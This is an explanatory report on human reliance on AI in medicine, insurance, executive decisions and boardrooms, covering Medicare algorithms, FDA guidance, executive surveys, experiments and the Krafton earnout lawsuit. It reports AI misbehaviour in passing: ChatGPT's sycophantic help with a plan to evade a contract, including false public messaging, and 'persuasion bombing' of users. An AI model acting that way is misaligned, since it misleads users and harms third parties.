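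The federal agency that runs Medicare requires Medicare Advantage insurers, under its rules for 2024, to base their decisions on the individual patient. Under guidance from February 2024, an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay but may not stop paying because of that prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient first. The families suing UnitedHealth complain of denials between 2022 and March 2024, so most of that period came before the guidance.

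In January 2026 the same agency began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, which creates a new incentive to refuse.

### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that advises doctors as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts some of it. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains which software qualifies. Exempt software must use ordinary medical information rather than scans or signals such as ECGs, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

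The FDA recommends that developers meet this last condition by explaining in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports it. Software for emergencies generally doesn't meet the condition, because doctors don't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Developers have a commercial reason to show doctors their software's reasoning, since doing so can help them avoid the cost of FDA review.

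The test concerns what a doctor could do with the software, which is little guide to what she will do. The physicians in the CORA study read the passages behind each answer, and those passages still misled some of them. A hospital can also make review impossible in practice. For instance, if it took the lighter workload in the MASAI trial as a reason to hurry its remaining radiologists, they would have less time to question a score.

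The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation as too directive to qualify for the exemption. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list of options is not clearly safer, as Spitzer and colleagues' tests of radiologists showed, so the change does not necessarily bring physicians' judgement closer to being displaced.

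None of this covers tools like nH Predict. Ross and Herman note that the FDA evaluates AI that physicians use to detect disease, while the tools insurers use to decide whether to pay for treatment get no such scrutiny.

### Constraints that are older than AI

Insurers and hospitals were limiting doctors' choices long before they had AI. Grosser and colleagues list fixed budgets, clinical protocols, peer review and rules on who may refer a patient to whom. UnitedHealth argues that Congress created private Medicare plans partly so that insurers would control costs, and that they do this by reviewing whether patients need care. In 1987 a federal court ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that Medicare's contractors could not use blanket rules to refuse physical therapy.

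Payment rules also distorted decisions in the other direction, because nursing facilities once earned more by keeping patients longer. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, recalled that many Medicare patients stayed for 20 days because the rules allowed it. Some of the stays naviHealth shortened were probably too long.

Insurers can also refuse more care without AI. According to the Senate subcommittee, Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company trained reviewers in how to assess and refuse requests for this care. The investigators found no evidence of how far Humana used AI to deny these requests.

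AI adds a specific expectation for every patient. Under a guideline that most people with a broken hip need about three weeks, a manager has little reason to fault a nurse who keeps one of them for four. When the prediction is 16.6 days, any longer stay becomes a deviation, and a computer can add up each employee's deviations every month. The prediction also makes a general rule look like an assessment of the individual patient. In a training document, naviHealth told coordinators how to answer a nurse who thought a patient was not safe to leave. They were to say that the prediction already allowed for the severity of similar patients' conditions and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" which left the nurse to prove that her patient was an exception.

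The same prediction can help a clinician who is free to depart from it. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the tool gave them a useful idea of what a patient would need, and blamed the problems on how managers applied it. The records that UnitedHealth must now produce could help test that claim. They go back to November 2017, before the company used nH Predict for its members, and cover the years in which naviHealth narrowed the target from 3% to 1%. If coordinators asked for fewer extensions as the target tightened, while the tool and the patients stayed much the same, pressure from managers would be the likelier cause of the drop.

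## What surveys and experiments show about chief executives

Chief executives have more freedom than most doctors to decide how far to follow AI, but researchers have rarely observed how they use it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and technology companies paid for several of them. In those surveys, many executives say they would let AI change their decisions. A larger survey by economists found that about 70% of executives use AI for an hour a week or less. In the best-known experiment, researchers asked executives to forecast a share price, which is a small part of a chief executive's job.

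### What executives tell technology companies

The most widely quoted figures come from the software company SAP's survey of 300 US executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. According to *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), 44% of the executives "would override a decision they had already planned to make based on AI insights", 38% would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf, and 74% had more confidence in its advice than in advice from family and friends.

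SAP worded the 74% finding differently in its infographic *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), where the executives trusted AI over "colleagues and friends" for business advice. Trusting AI over a colleague such as the finance director is a much bigger step than trusting it over a relative, who may know less about the business. In the press, *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice* (Lazarus, 2025) reported that 44% "defer to the technology's reasoning over their own insights", describing as current practice something the executives had only said they would do.

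Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems in real time, surveyed 200 UK business leaders. According to its press release, published by Finance Derivative as *UK bosses can’t make decisions without AI*, 62% of leaders use AI to make most of their decisions, 70% second-guess their own judgement when AI disagrees with it, and 46% rely on AI more than on colleagues' advice. On the web page for the full report, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, the 62% "use AI to make their decisions", which could include leaders who use it only occasionally. The same page reports that 59% still often rely on gut instinct.

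The Capgemini Research Institute, part of the consulting and technology firm Capgemini, surveyed 500 executives, including 100 chief executives, at organisations with revenue above $10 billion for *Inside the C-Suite* (2026). Only 17% used AI as standard practice at several stages of strategic decisions. Another 42% used it for isolated decisions, and 31% were experimenting with it.

Capgemini also asked what executives usually do when AI contradicts their judgement:

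| Usual response | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Explain their reasoning to the AI, examine its reasoning and work towards a better decision | 39% |
| Discuss the recommendation with their team | 27% |
| Have the AI redo the analysis or make a new recommendation | 17% |
| Override the AI | 16% |
| Follow the AI | 1% |

Capgemini adds the first and third rows and concludes that 56% of executives collaborate with AI. But an executive who has the AI redo its analysis until the result matches her view is not really collaborating. Explaining her reasoning to an LLM may not protect her judgement. Capgemini cites a Harvard study of "persuasion bombing", in which people questioned an AI's answer and it responded by trying to persuade them.

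IBM, which sells AI systems to large companies, ran the largest of the company surveys. *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and territories and found that 64% were comfortable making major strategic decisions "based on AI-generated input". IBM's press release (2026) describes them as comfortable using AI "to help inform" such decisions. Either description would fit both a chief executive who reads an AI summary of a market before deciding to enter it and one who enters it because the AI recommended it.

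IBM's respondents also estimated that AI makes 25% of their companies' operational decisions without human intervention, and expected that share to reach 48% by 2030. IBM's examples include updating prices and rerouting shipments. Companies hand these decisions over openly, and few would have reached a chief executive. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* misreports the forecast as a finding that 48% of chief executives believe AI can handle some decisions alone by 2030.

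Executives' forecasts about AI deserve some caution. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives IBM surveyed expected advanced AI to be mainly a source of growth by 2026. In 2026, only 10% said it was, but IBM had by then changed its definition of advanced AI from generative AI to AI agents.

### What economists found

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom was one of the paper's 13 authors, and *Fortune* reported on the survey in March 2026.

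| Executives' own use of AI in a typical working week | Share |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

The average was about 1.5 hours a week, and chief executives used AI more than other executives did.

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 employees in the US, where executives averaged 1.7 hours of AI use a week and employees 1.8. They describe the two groups' use as about the same, though the executives and employees mostly work at different companies. *Fortune*'s headline on the article by Zillman (2026), *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, suggests a wide gap. The survey is better evidence that executives use AI lightly than that they use it less than their staff.

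These figures are hard to reconcile with Confluent's. A chief executive who makes 50 decisions a week and uses AI for 30 of them, at three minutes each, would spend an hour and a half a week on AI, but only 31% of the economists' sample spent more than an hour. Confluent's claim that 62% of leaders use AI for most decisions could be true only if its respondents were very different from the economists' sample, or if they understood "use AI" or "decisions" very loosely.

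The economists' survey counts only the time executives themselves spend on AI, so it doesn't show that they keep their judgement. A finance chief who never opens ChatGPT may approve a budget built on forecasts her staff took from it, and an executive can adopt a disastrous recommendation from AI in five minutes.

### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys sampled different kinds of companies, so executives could answer honestly and still give very different accounts. Capgemini's respondents all worked for organisations with revenue above $10 billion, while Yotzov and colleagues aimed to represent each country's businesses, most of which are small. In Yotzov and colleagues' UK data, larger and more productive companies are more likely to use AI.

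The surveys' reliability also depends on whether the respondents really are executives. Yotzov and colleagues mostly used panels run by central banks. In the US and UK, recruiters telephone people to confirm their job and company before admitting them, and participants are unpaid. They warn that paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups can attract people who lie about their jobs, and cite research in which the share of impostors reached 80%. SAP's method note describes an email invitation and an online survey but no identity checks, so impostors are harder to rule out. Confluent included founders among the leaders it surveyed, so its "bosses" may include people who run very small firms.

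SAP also overstated its survey's precision. It reported a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but the usual formula for 300 respondents gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300), or about 5.7 points. A margin of 3.1 points would require about 1,000 respondents. The margin for Confluent's survey of 200 is about seven points. None of these margins includes errors from surveying the wrong people or wording a question badly.

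Small differences in wording can produce large differences in survey results. SAP's finding that 48% of executives used generative AI daily is compatible with an average of 1.5 hours a week, because someone who uses it for ten minutes every working day uses it for only 50 minutes a week. Answers about trust also depend on wording. In Confluent's survey, 79% trusted AI to help them make complex decisions, while a report from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, cited by Fortune, found that only 6% of companies fully trust AI to run core business practices. Many people could truthfully agree with the first statement but not the second.

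The companies that pay for surveys also choose what to ask and what to publicise. SAP's release ends by recommending an SAP data product. Confluent found that 91% of leaders would feel more confident using AI with real-time data, which its software supplies, and that 85% were looking to hire a "Data Streaming Engineer". It is hard to believe that so many UK business leaders want to fill such a specialised job. Either the sample was unusual or respondents were agreeing with whatever was put to them, and either would cast doubt on the 62% figure too. Confluent also benefits from some alarm about AI, since its spokesman warned of "blind trust" in it and offered better data as the remedy.

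Executives have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI. *A Path for CEOs on AI* cites a survey by the software company Dataiku in which 80% of chief executives felt that their jobs were at risk if they could not show clear gains from AI that year. Few executives under that pressure would want to tell a pollster that they ignore it. Others may hide how much they use it. Capgemini cites an SAP study in which 54% of top executives admitted to concealing their AI habits, so surveys could understate some executives' use and overstate that of others.

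The timing of the surveys does not explain the gap. UK executives' average use of AI rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week during 2025, so later surveys should find more reliance on it. Yet SAP found some of the strongest trust in a survey it did in December 2024, about a year before the economists did theirs.

### Willingness to defer is not deference

Even with a perfect sample, SAP's question would not measure deference. Suppose a chief executive plans to open a factory in Poland, and an AI system points out that the site has no rail link. She checks, then chooses another site. In the words of SAP's question, she has let AI override a planned decision, but she has also exercised her judgement well. She would have given the same answer if she had moved the factory because the AI ranked another site higher, without asking why.

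Confluent's figure of 70% has the same problem. It is sensible for leaders to second-guess themselves when a well-informed adviser disagrees, and the question didn't cover what they did next. Some may have found a mistake in their own reasoning or in the AI's, and others may simply have given in.

None of the surveys establishes whether the AI's advice was right, so they cannot measure uptake or resistance. An executive who says she would follow AI might do so only when it was right. Another who says she never would might still pick up its errors from briefing papers written with AI. People are also bad at identifying what influenced them, particularly if the influence came early, when they were deciding which options to consider.

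SAP found that 44% of executives would let AI override them, while Capgemini found that 1% usually follow AI when it contradicts them. These results do not conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. SAP asked whether AI could change an executive's mind. Capgemini asked for the most common response from a list that included several more respectable options, such as "collaborate to reach a better decision", and few people running a large company would choose "follow AI's recommendation" over those.

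In Capgemini's survey, 47% of all executives reported that AI had at least noticeably improved the quality of their decisions, though nobody checked the decisions themselves. Those who used AI mainly to challenge their thinking reported more improvement than those who used it for emails and notes. Executives who are enthusiastic about AI probably use it in more ambitious ways and also rate its results more generously, so this difference may not show that arguing with AI is useful.

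### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In an experiment published by *Harvard Business Review*, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*). According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, participants saw a chart of the recent price and forecast where it would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT on their own or to talk to other participants in small groups, and everyone forecast again.

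Executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. This experiment is much better evidence than a survey because it recorded executives' forecasts before and after they received advice and compared them with a real outcome.

One reason may be that LLMs are poor at this task. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave LLMs past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. The models forecast that trends would continue, although individual shares tend to reverse after a run in one direction. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges for likely returns were too narrow. If ChatGPT made the same errors with Nvidia's chart, executives who trusted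 it would have become more optimistic and more certain.

Asking the AI to avoid such biases may not help much. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Clifton Green, who co-wrote the study, said that the models showed these biases even though they evidently contained knowledge of the research on them. Rewording the prompt only modestly reduced the tendency to follow past trends.

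The accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's share price happened to move. Suppose a share costs $130 and typically moves by about $16 in a month, with no tendency to rise or fall. If ChatGPT leads a group to raise its average forecast from $135 to $140, the new forecast will be more accurate whenever the price ends above $137.50, which would happen in about a third of months. Everyone who forecasts in the same month is judged against the same price, so 300 participants provide far fewer than 300 independent tests. The shift towards optimism is a more reliable finding than the loss of accuracy, because it does not depend on the price.

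One group worked alone with a machine while the other talked to people, so the groups also differed in more than their source of advice. An executive who spent the same time alone with analysts' reports might have become overconfident too, and discussion may have helped because someone in each discussion had doubts. The comparison is still useful for a chief executive choosing between asking ChatGPT and calling a colleague, but it doesn't show what would happen if she did both.

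The change in the average forecast also cannot show whether executives copied ChatGPT's number or considered its account of chip demand and found it convincing.

### Experiments on students, consultants and shopkeepers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments did not involve executives or business decisions.

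Participants solved short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

In the first experiment, participants scored 25 percentage points higher than people without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and telling them how they were doing improved their scores, but wrong AI answers still did harm.

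These experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so they are good evidence that people accept wrong answers they could have avoided. They are weaker evidence about chief executives, because bat-and-ball puzzles don't draw on professional experience, and experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. A chief executive might also resist wrong advice about her own industry, but she has to decide on matters outside her experience too, such as a lawsuit or a cyberattack.

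In 2023, the consulting firm BCG had its own consultants use GPT-4 on more realistic business tasks. Around 90% of participants did better at generating creative ideas with AI. On a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, many accepted its misleading output without question, and they performed 23% worse than people who worked without it. Current models could probably solve that problem, so the figure is weak evidence of how often AI misleads consultants now. Still, business training alone did not protect the participants when the AI was wrong.

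A trial in Kenya tested something closer to a chief executive's work, because the participants ran their own businesses and bore the consequences of their decisions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave 640 small-business owners either a standard business guide or an AI adviser that used GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. Over about five months, the AI adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit on average.

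The average combined two opposite effects. Owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start did 15% to 20% better with the AI adviser, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did 8% to 10% worse. Judging by the messages, one possible reason is that struggling owners asked about harder problems. They may also have been worse at choosing which suggestions to follow, or have had less money to carry them out.

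If the main difference was how owners chose among the AI's suggestions, their own judgement made the advice valuable, and a chief executive who stopped using hers would lose most of the benefit. But the trial measured business results, not how much owners deferred to the AI. An owner who followed every suggestion and one who rejected most of them could have earned the same profit, and the results would not distinguish them. A kiosk in Kenya is also very different from a multinational company, where hundreds of people help to carry out a decision.

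### Why strategy is harder to test than diagnosis

A pathologist can often tell within days whether a physician's diagnosis was right. When a chief executive buys a competitor, it may take five years to find out whether the purchase paid off. By then, a recession, a new technology or a change of management may have affected the result more than her decision did, and the AI system that advised her will be long out of date.

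Researchers would need data on many decisions to detect an effect of AI advice despite that noise. Suppose the advice raised the share of successful acquisitions from 50% to 60%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need nearly 400 acquisitions made with AI advice and as many made without it. No single company buys nearly that many businesses, and few chief executives would let a researcher decide at random whether AI advises them.

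Even in hindsight, a company that bought a competitor cannot know what would have happened if it had built its own product instead. A chief executive also influences the outcome after she decides, by moving her best people to the project or cutting its budget. An AI recommendation may therefore succeed partly because she believed in it. Competitors also react, and if they all consult similar AI systems, advice that would have been good for one company may be useless to everyone. In Capgemini's survey, 42% of executives named stale ideas from widespread use of AI as one of the three biggest risks.

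Forecasts are easier to score than decisions, which is one reason to study them, but a good forecast doesn't determine what a company should do. Two chief executives could agree that a market will grow by 8% a year and sensibly disagree about entering it, because one company has cash to spare and the other is in debt.

Researchers would not need to know the best strategy to test whether executives defer to AI. They could give some executives a file on a takeover target and an AI summary that gets one important fact wrong, such as the date a large loan falls due. That date has a correct answer, even though whether to buy the company is a matter of opinion. A second group would get the file with a correct summary, and a third would get only the file. Comparing the three groups would show how often executives checked the summary and how much the error changed their decisions.

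Researchers can also vary the advice and see whether decisions follow it. In an experiment described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas on health equity, with GPT-4 recommending which to pass or fail. No one could know at that stage which ideas would work, but researchers can still measure whether people judge the same idea differently after seeing a recommendation. The participants were not described as executives, though executives often have to choose which of many uncertain proposals to fund.

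Lawsuits occasionally provide evidence about actual decisions too, when they expose an executive's conversations with a chatbot, as in the court case over the games company Krafton. But cases that reach court are unusual, and people rarely sue over good decisions.

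## Krafton: a chief executive who acted on a chatbot's plan

The best-documented case of a chief executive acting on AI advice comes from a lawsuit about a video game. In 2025 Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, asked ChatGPT how to get out of a payment that could reach $250 million. Krafton then carried out most of ChatGPT's plan. Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, set out the facts in her opinion of 16 March 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, after a three-day trial with more than 1,500 exhibits (Will, 2026).

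### What Krafton had promised

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also agreed to pay an earnout, an additional sum of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. The formula used revenue from the studio's best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025, and the sellers could extend that deadline by six months. Each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million added $3.12 to the earnout, so the sellers would receive the full amount if revenue reached about $150 million (69.8 + 250 ÷ 3.12 ≈ 150).

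A buyer can shrink an earnout by holding back a game until the deadline has passed. The contract guarded against this by leaving control of the studio to its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and to Ted Gill, who ran the business side. They would decide what to make and when to launch it as long as any one of them still worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious wrongdoing, such as a felony or intentional dishonesty.

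### From a sales forecast to a takeover

The studio planned to sell an early, unfinished version of *Subnautica 2* from August 2025 and improve it using players' comments. In May, Krafton's finance team forecast that this release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice what Krafton thought the whole studio was worth to it. Kim had led the acquisition and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He wrote to a colleague that a company director who was a pushover would even be in breach of duty.

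That colleague was Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, and she tried to restrain him. She told him that the game was not in such bad shape, which could count against Krafton in a lawsuit. On 2 June she warned that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not free Krafton from paying the earnout if the game sold well, and that the company might face "lawsuit and reputation risk".

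Kim consulted ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park that under the contract Krafton could "only be dragged around", and asked her to contact the Legal Department. Moments later she sent him the clause that kept the studio's leaders in control as long as any of them remained.

Kim kept consulting ChatGPT and, at its suggestion, set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Will found that Krafton followed most of the strategy's recommendations over the next month, and she matched three of them to the company's actions.

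| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's own websites saying it had asked the founders to lead the game again, and falsely adding that they were considering it |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the main online shop for its PC games |
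| Prepare material for a legal defence | Had the Legal Department send the founders a letter of demands, and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

Krafton also negotiated with Gill to settle the earnout, but the talks stalled. On 27 June Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations, told Kim that a takeover might be easier. "Set a date," Kim replied. On 1 July Krafton sent all three leaders dismissal letters. The only reason given in the letters was that they intended to release the game too early. Krafton also filled the studio's board with its own people, who resolved that the game could not come out without their approval.

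### The ruling and the settlement

The studio's former shareholders sued. During the case, Krafton dropped its original reason for the dismissals and offered two others. It argued that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement, and that all three leaders had copied huge numbers of company files.

Will rejected both arguments as pretexts. The founders had cut back their work, in Cleveland's case to about four hours a week, but Krafton had known about this and accepted it. Copying the files was wrong, but the three had done it to protect the studio's work during a takeover attempt, and they returned the files when Krafton asked. Neither the reduced work nor the copying was intentionally dishonest, so Krafton had broken the contract.

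She ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and let him decide when to release the game. She did not reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the control the contract promised. She also extended the earnout deadline to 15 September 2026, adding the 258 days Gill had been out of his job. A second phase of the case would decide whether Krafton owed damages.

That phase never produced a ruling. Krafton disagreed with the decision and said it was evaluating its options (Hals, *US court rules against S Korean gaming company*), but there is no sign that it appealed. The two sides kept fighting over the game's early release (Parreno, 2026, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*) until they settled on 1 July 2026. Gill left again, the studio's staff received bonuses, and both sides agreed to end all pending proceedings (Holt, 2026,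 *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). Krafton did not disclose the detailed terms, according to a Korean news report (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*).

By then the game had sold more than 4 million copies. Krafton's finance team had expected sales of 1.67 million to trigger the earnout, so Kim was right to expect a large bill.

### Did ChatGPT displace Kim's judgement?

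Much of the press coverage put ChatGPT at the centre of the story. Hals wrote of a takeover plan "hatched by ChatGPT". In *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, published in *Fortune*, Gioino (2026) wrote that Kim bypassed his own legal team. 404 Media made a similar claim in its headline, *CEO Asks ChatGPT How to Void $250 Million Contract, Ignores His Lawyers*. In this version of events, Kim relied on an agreeable chatbot instead of lawyers who would have stopped him.

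In *The CEOs Chatbot History At Trial*, the lawyers Levine and Medina (2026) blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to please and validate their users. They write that a chatbot may advise someone not to try to avoid a payment and still suggest ways to do it. ChatGPT did much the same for Kim.

But the opinion does not show that Kim bypassed his lawyers. He had brought in the Legal Department by the end of May, before the first ChatGPT exchange that Will describes, and he asked for its help again right after that exchange. Its lawyers then wrote the letter of demands. The warnings in the opinion come from Park, who ran corporate development. The opinion does not include the lawyers' advice, so they may have objected in private, but they helped carry out the plan. Kim also had an agreeable human adviser, Yoon.

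The evidence better fits the view that Kim used a chatbot to pursue an aim he already had. He resented the contract and was considering dismissals before the first ChatGPT advice in the court record. The summary of ChatGPT's strategy that Will quotes does not include the dismissals, which were central to Krafton's breach, although the full version may have included them.

Kim also treated ChatGPT much as he treated Park. Each told him that the earnout would be hard to avoid, and neither changed his aim. He then accepted ChatGPT's advice once it offered a way forward. In an experiment, this would count as rejecting right advice and following wrong advice. It doesn't look like simple automation bias, because Kim had already disregarded the chatbot when its answer didn't suit him. A warning that chatbots make mistakes would have been little use to him, because the answer he disregarded was the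 sound one.

ChatGPT may still have affected how Kim acted. It suggested the task force and turned a grievance into an organised campaign. An employee asked to write the same plan might have objected, or taken a week over it while Kim calmed down. At least one employee had doubts. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think people were inventing excuses not to pay.

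Kim could also have noticed that the plan conflicted with the contract. ChatGPT recommended locking down the studio's publishing rights, but the clause Park had sent him gave the studio's leaders control over launches. He may have seen the conflict and gambled that a lawsuit would cost less than $192 million, which would have been his own judgement, though a poor one. Or he may never have compared the plan with the clause, in which case ChatGPT's output determined an important part of what Krafton did.

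Kim's original questions would help decide between these possibilities. The idea of seizing the studio's publishing rights may have come from ChatGPT if he asked neutrally what his options were, but it was his own if he asked how to seize them. However, he admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant chats, including the one about cancelling the earnout. His message to Park about it reads, in the court's translation, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out." The word "starts" may mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, but nobody can check this without the deleted chat.

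### What the court said about human judgement

Will's opinion contains no remark that executives are expected to exercise independent human judgement and not outsource good-faith decisions to AI, although Gioino reports one. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court* more carefully describes this duty as implied in US law and the breach of contract as the main issue.

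Will had to decide whether Krafton had valid grounds to dismiss the studio's leaders and take control. She would presumably have reached the same answer if a consultant had written the plan. ChatGPT's output mattered because it helped to show that Krafton wanted to avoid the earnout and found its reasons for the dismissals afterwards. The studio's sellers brought the case, not Krafton's shareholders, so it did not test whether Kim had failed in any duty to his own company, and it sets no rule on how far a chief executive may rely on AI.

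### Chat logs as evidence

Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT became evidence because he had pasted its answers into Slack messages to colleagues, and Krafton handed those messages over. Attorney-client privilege usually lets people in American courts keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of evidence, but Levine and Medina say Krafton never claimed it for these messages. The law firm Sidley Austin says in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that the advice was not privileged because it did not come through a lawyer, but Will did not rule on the question.

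Other courts have disagreed about whether AI chats are protected from disclosure in lawsuits. Levine and Medina describe four rulings from 2026. In *U.S. v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York refused to protect chats in which a defendant used Claude to outline his defence, because the chatbot's terms gave him no reason to expect confidentiality. Courts in Michigan, Colorado and Texas did protect chats as work product. The Michigan and Texas courts reasoned that giving information to a chatbot does not disclose it to an opponent. Those three rulings concerned people already involved in lawsuits. A chief executive who asks a chatbot about a business decision before any lawsuit, with company lawyers available, probably has a weaker claim to protection.

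Levine and Medina also point out that asking a chatbot can be risky. If an executive asks whether a payment is due and then acts against the answer, a court may conclude that she knew she was breaking the contract. This gives her a reason to follow the chatbot's warning, but also to avoid asking or to delete the chat.

Both sides in the Krafton case had such worries. On the day of the dismissals, Cleveland suggested that McGuire and Gill check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything "incriminating". Levine and Medina say Krafton's missing queries dated from before anyone could reasonably have expected a lawsuit, which is debatable because Park had mentioned "potential litigation" to Kim by about 1 June. The two sides settled before the court decided whether either should face consequences for deleting chats.

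The public knows about Kim's plan only because a very large payment was at stake, the sellers took the case to trial, and copies of ChatGPT's answers survived in Slack. The case cannot show how often chief executives act on a chatbot's plan, because an executive who heeds ChatGPT's warning and pays will probably never appear in a court record, and neither will one who follows a bad plan that nobody challenges.

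## What AI does in the boardroom

A board of directors is supposed to check the chief executive's judgement by supervising her and approving the company's biggest decisions. Directors mostly use AI to prepare for meetings, by summarising their papers and suggesting questions. A few boards also use it to argue against proposals or break deadlocks, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI system a vote. AI summaries may affect more decisions than AI votes, because far more directors use the summaries.

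### How many directors use AI

Survey results differ widely. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey that the accounting and consulting firm ran with the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey that the research arm of Diligent, which sells board software, helped produce. OnBoard, which also sells board software, published its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), and PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) compares the views of executives and directors.

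| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Mostly company secretaries and in-house lawyers, March–April 2026 | 71% at public companies did not know whether directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months |
| OnBoard | Directors | 58% had used ChatGPT, and only 10% had not used AI |
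| PwC | 556 directors, in 2025 | 35% said their boards used AI to oversee the company |

Deloitte's result is compatible with the others because a company secretary cannot see what a director types into ChatGPT at home. Directors may not be entirely open about it either. In Corporate Board Member's survey, 49% had heard of directors using public AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no one who had put board papers into an unapproved tool.

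PwC also reports that 99% of executives want boards to use AI for oversight. However, it asked them how their board could best use AI, which assumes that the board should use it.

Of the public companies in Deloitte's survey, 47% did not expressly support using AI in board work, 51% had no AI policy for directors, and only 8% expected anyone to check the AI's output.

Many boards say they have at least discussed which decisions people should continue to lead. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) reports that the software firm Board Intelligence surveyed 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at companies in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East with turnover above £50 million. Of these, 84% said their boards had discussed the question, and Birchall reports that 49% were actively reviewing it.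 But 98% also said their boards discussed quantum computing, which is hard to believe and casts some doubt on their other answers. Board Intelligence also has an interest in the result, since it sells AI to boards.

### Summaries and suggested questions

One of its customers is Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank. In April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market, to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI "Boardroom Bot" in FTSE First* that the agent can read confidential papers and that its supplier has trained it to help with subjects such as cybersecurity and acquisitions.

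Lloyds describes the project as a trial. Its corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, told Retail Banker International that the aim was to prepare better for discussions "through faster analysis, and access to a broader range of perspectives". So far the bank mainly uses the agent to help executives prepare for meetings. Board Intelligence, which sells the agent, says it could also reduce human bias in decisions and help assess executives' performance.

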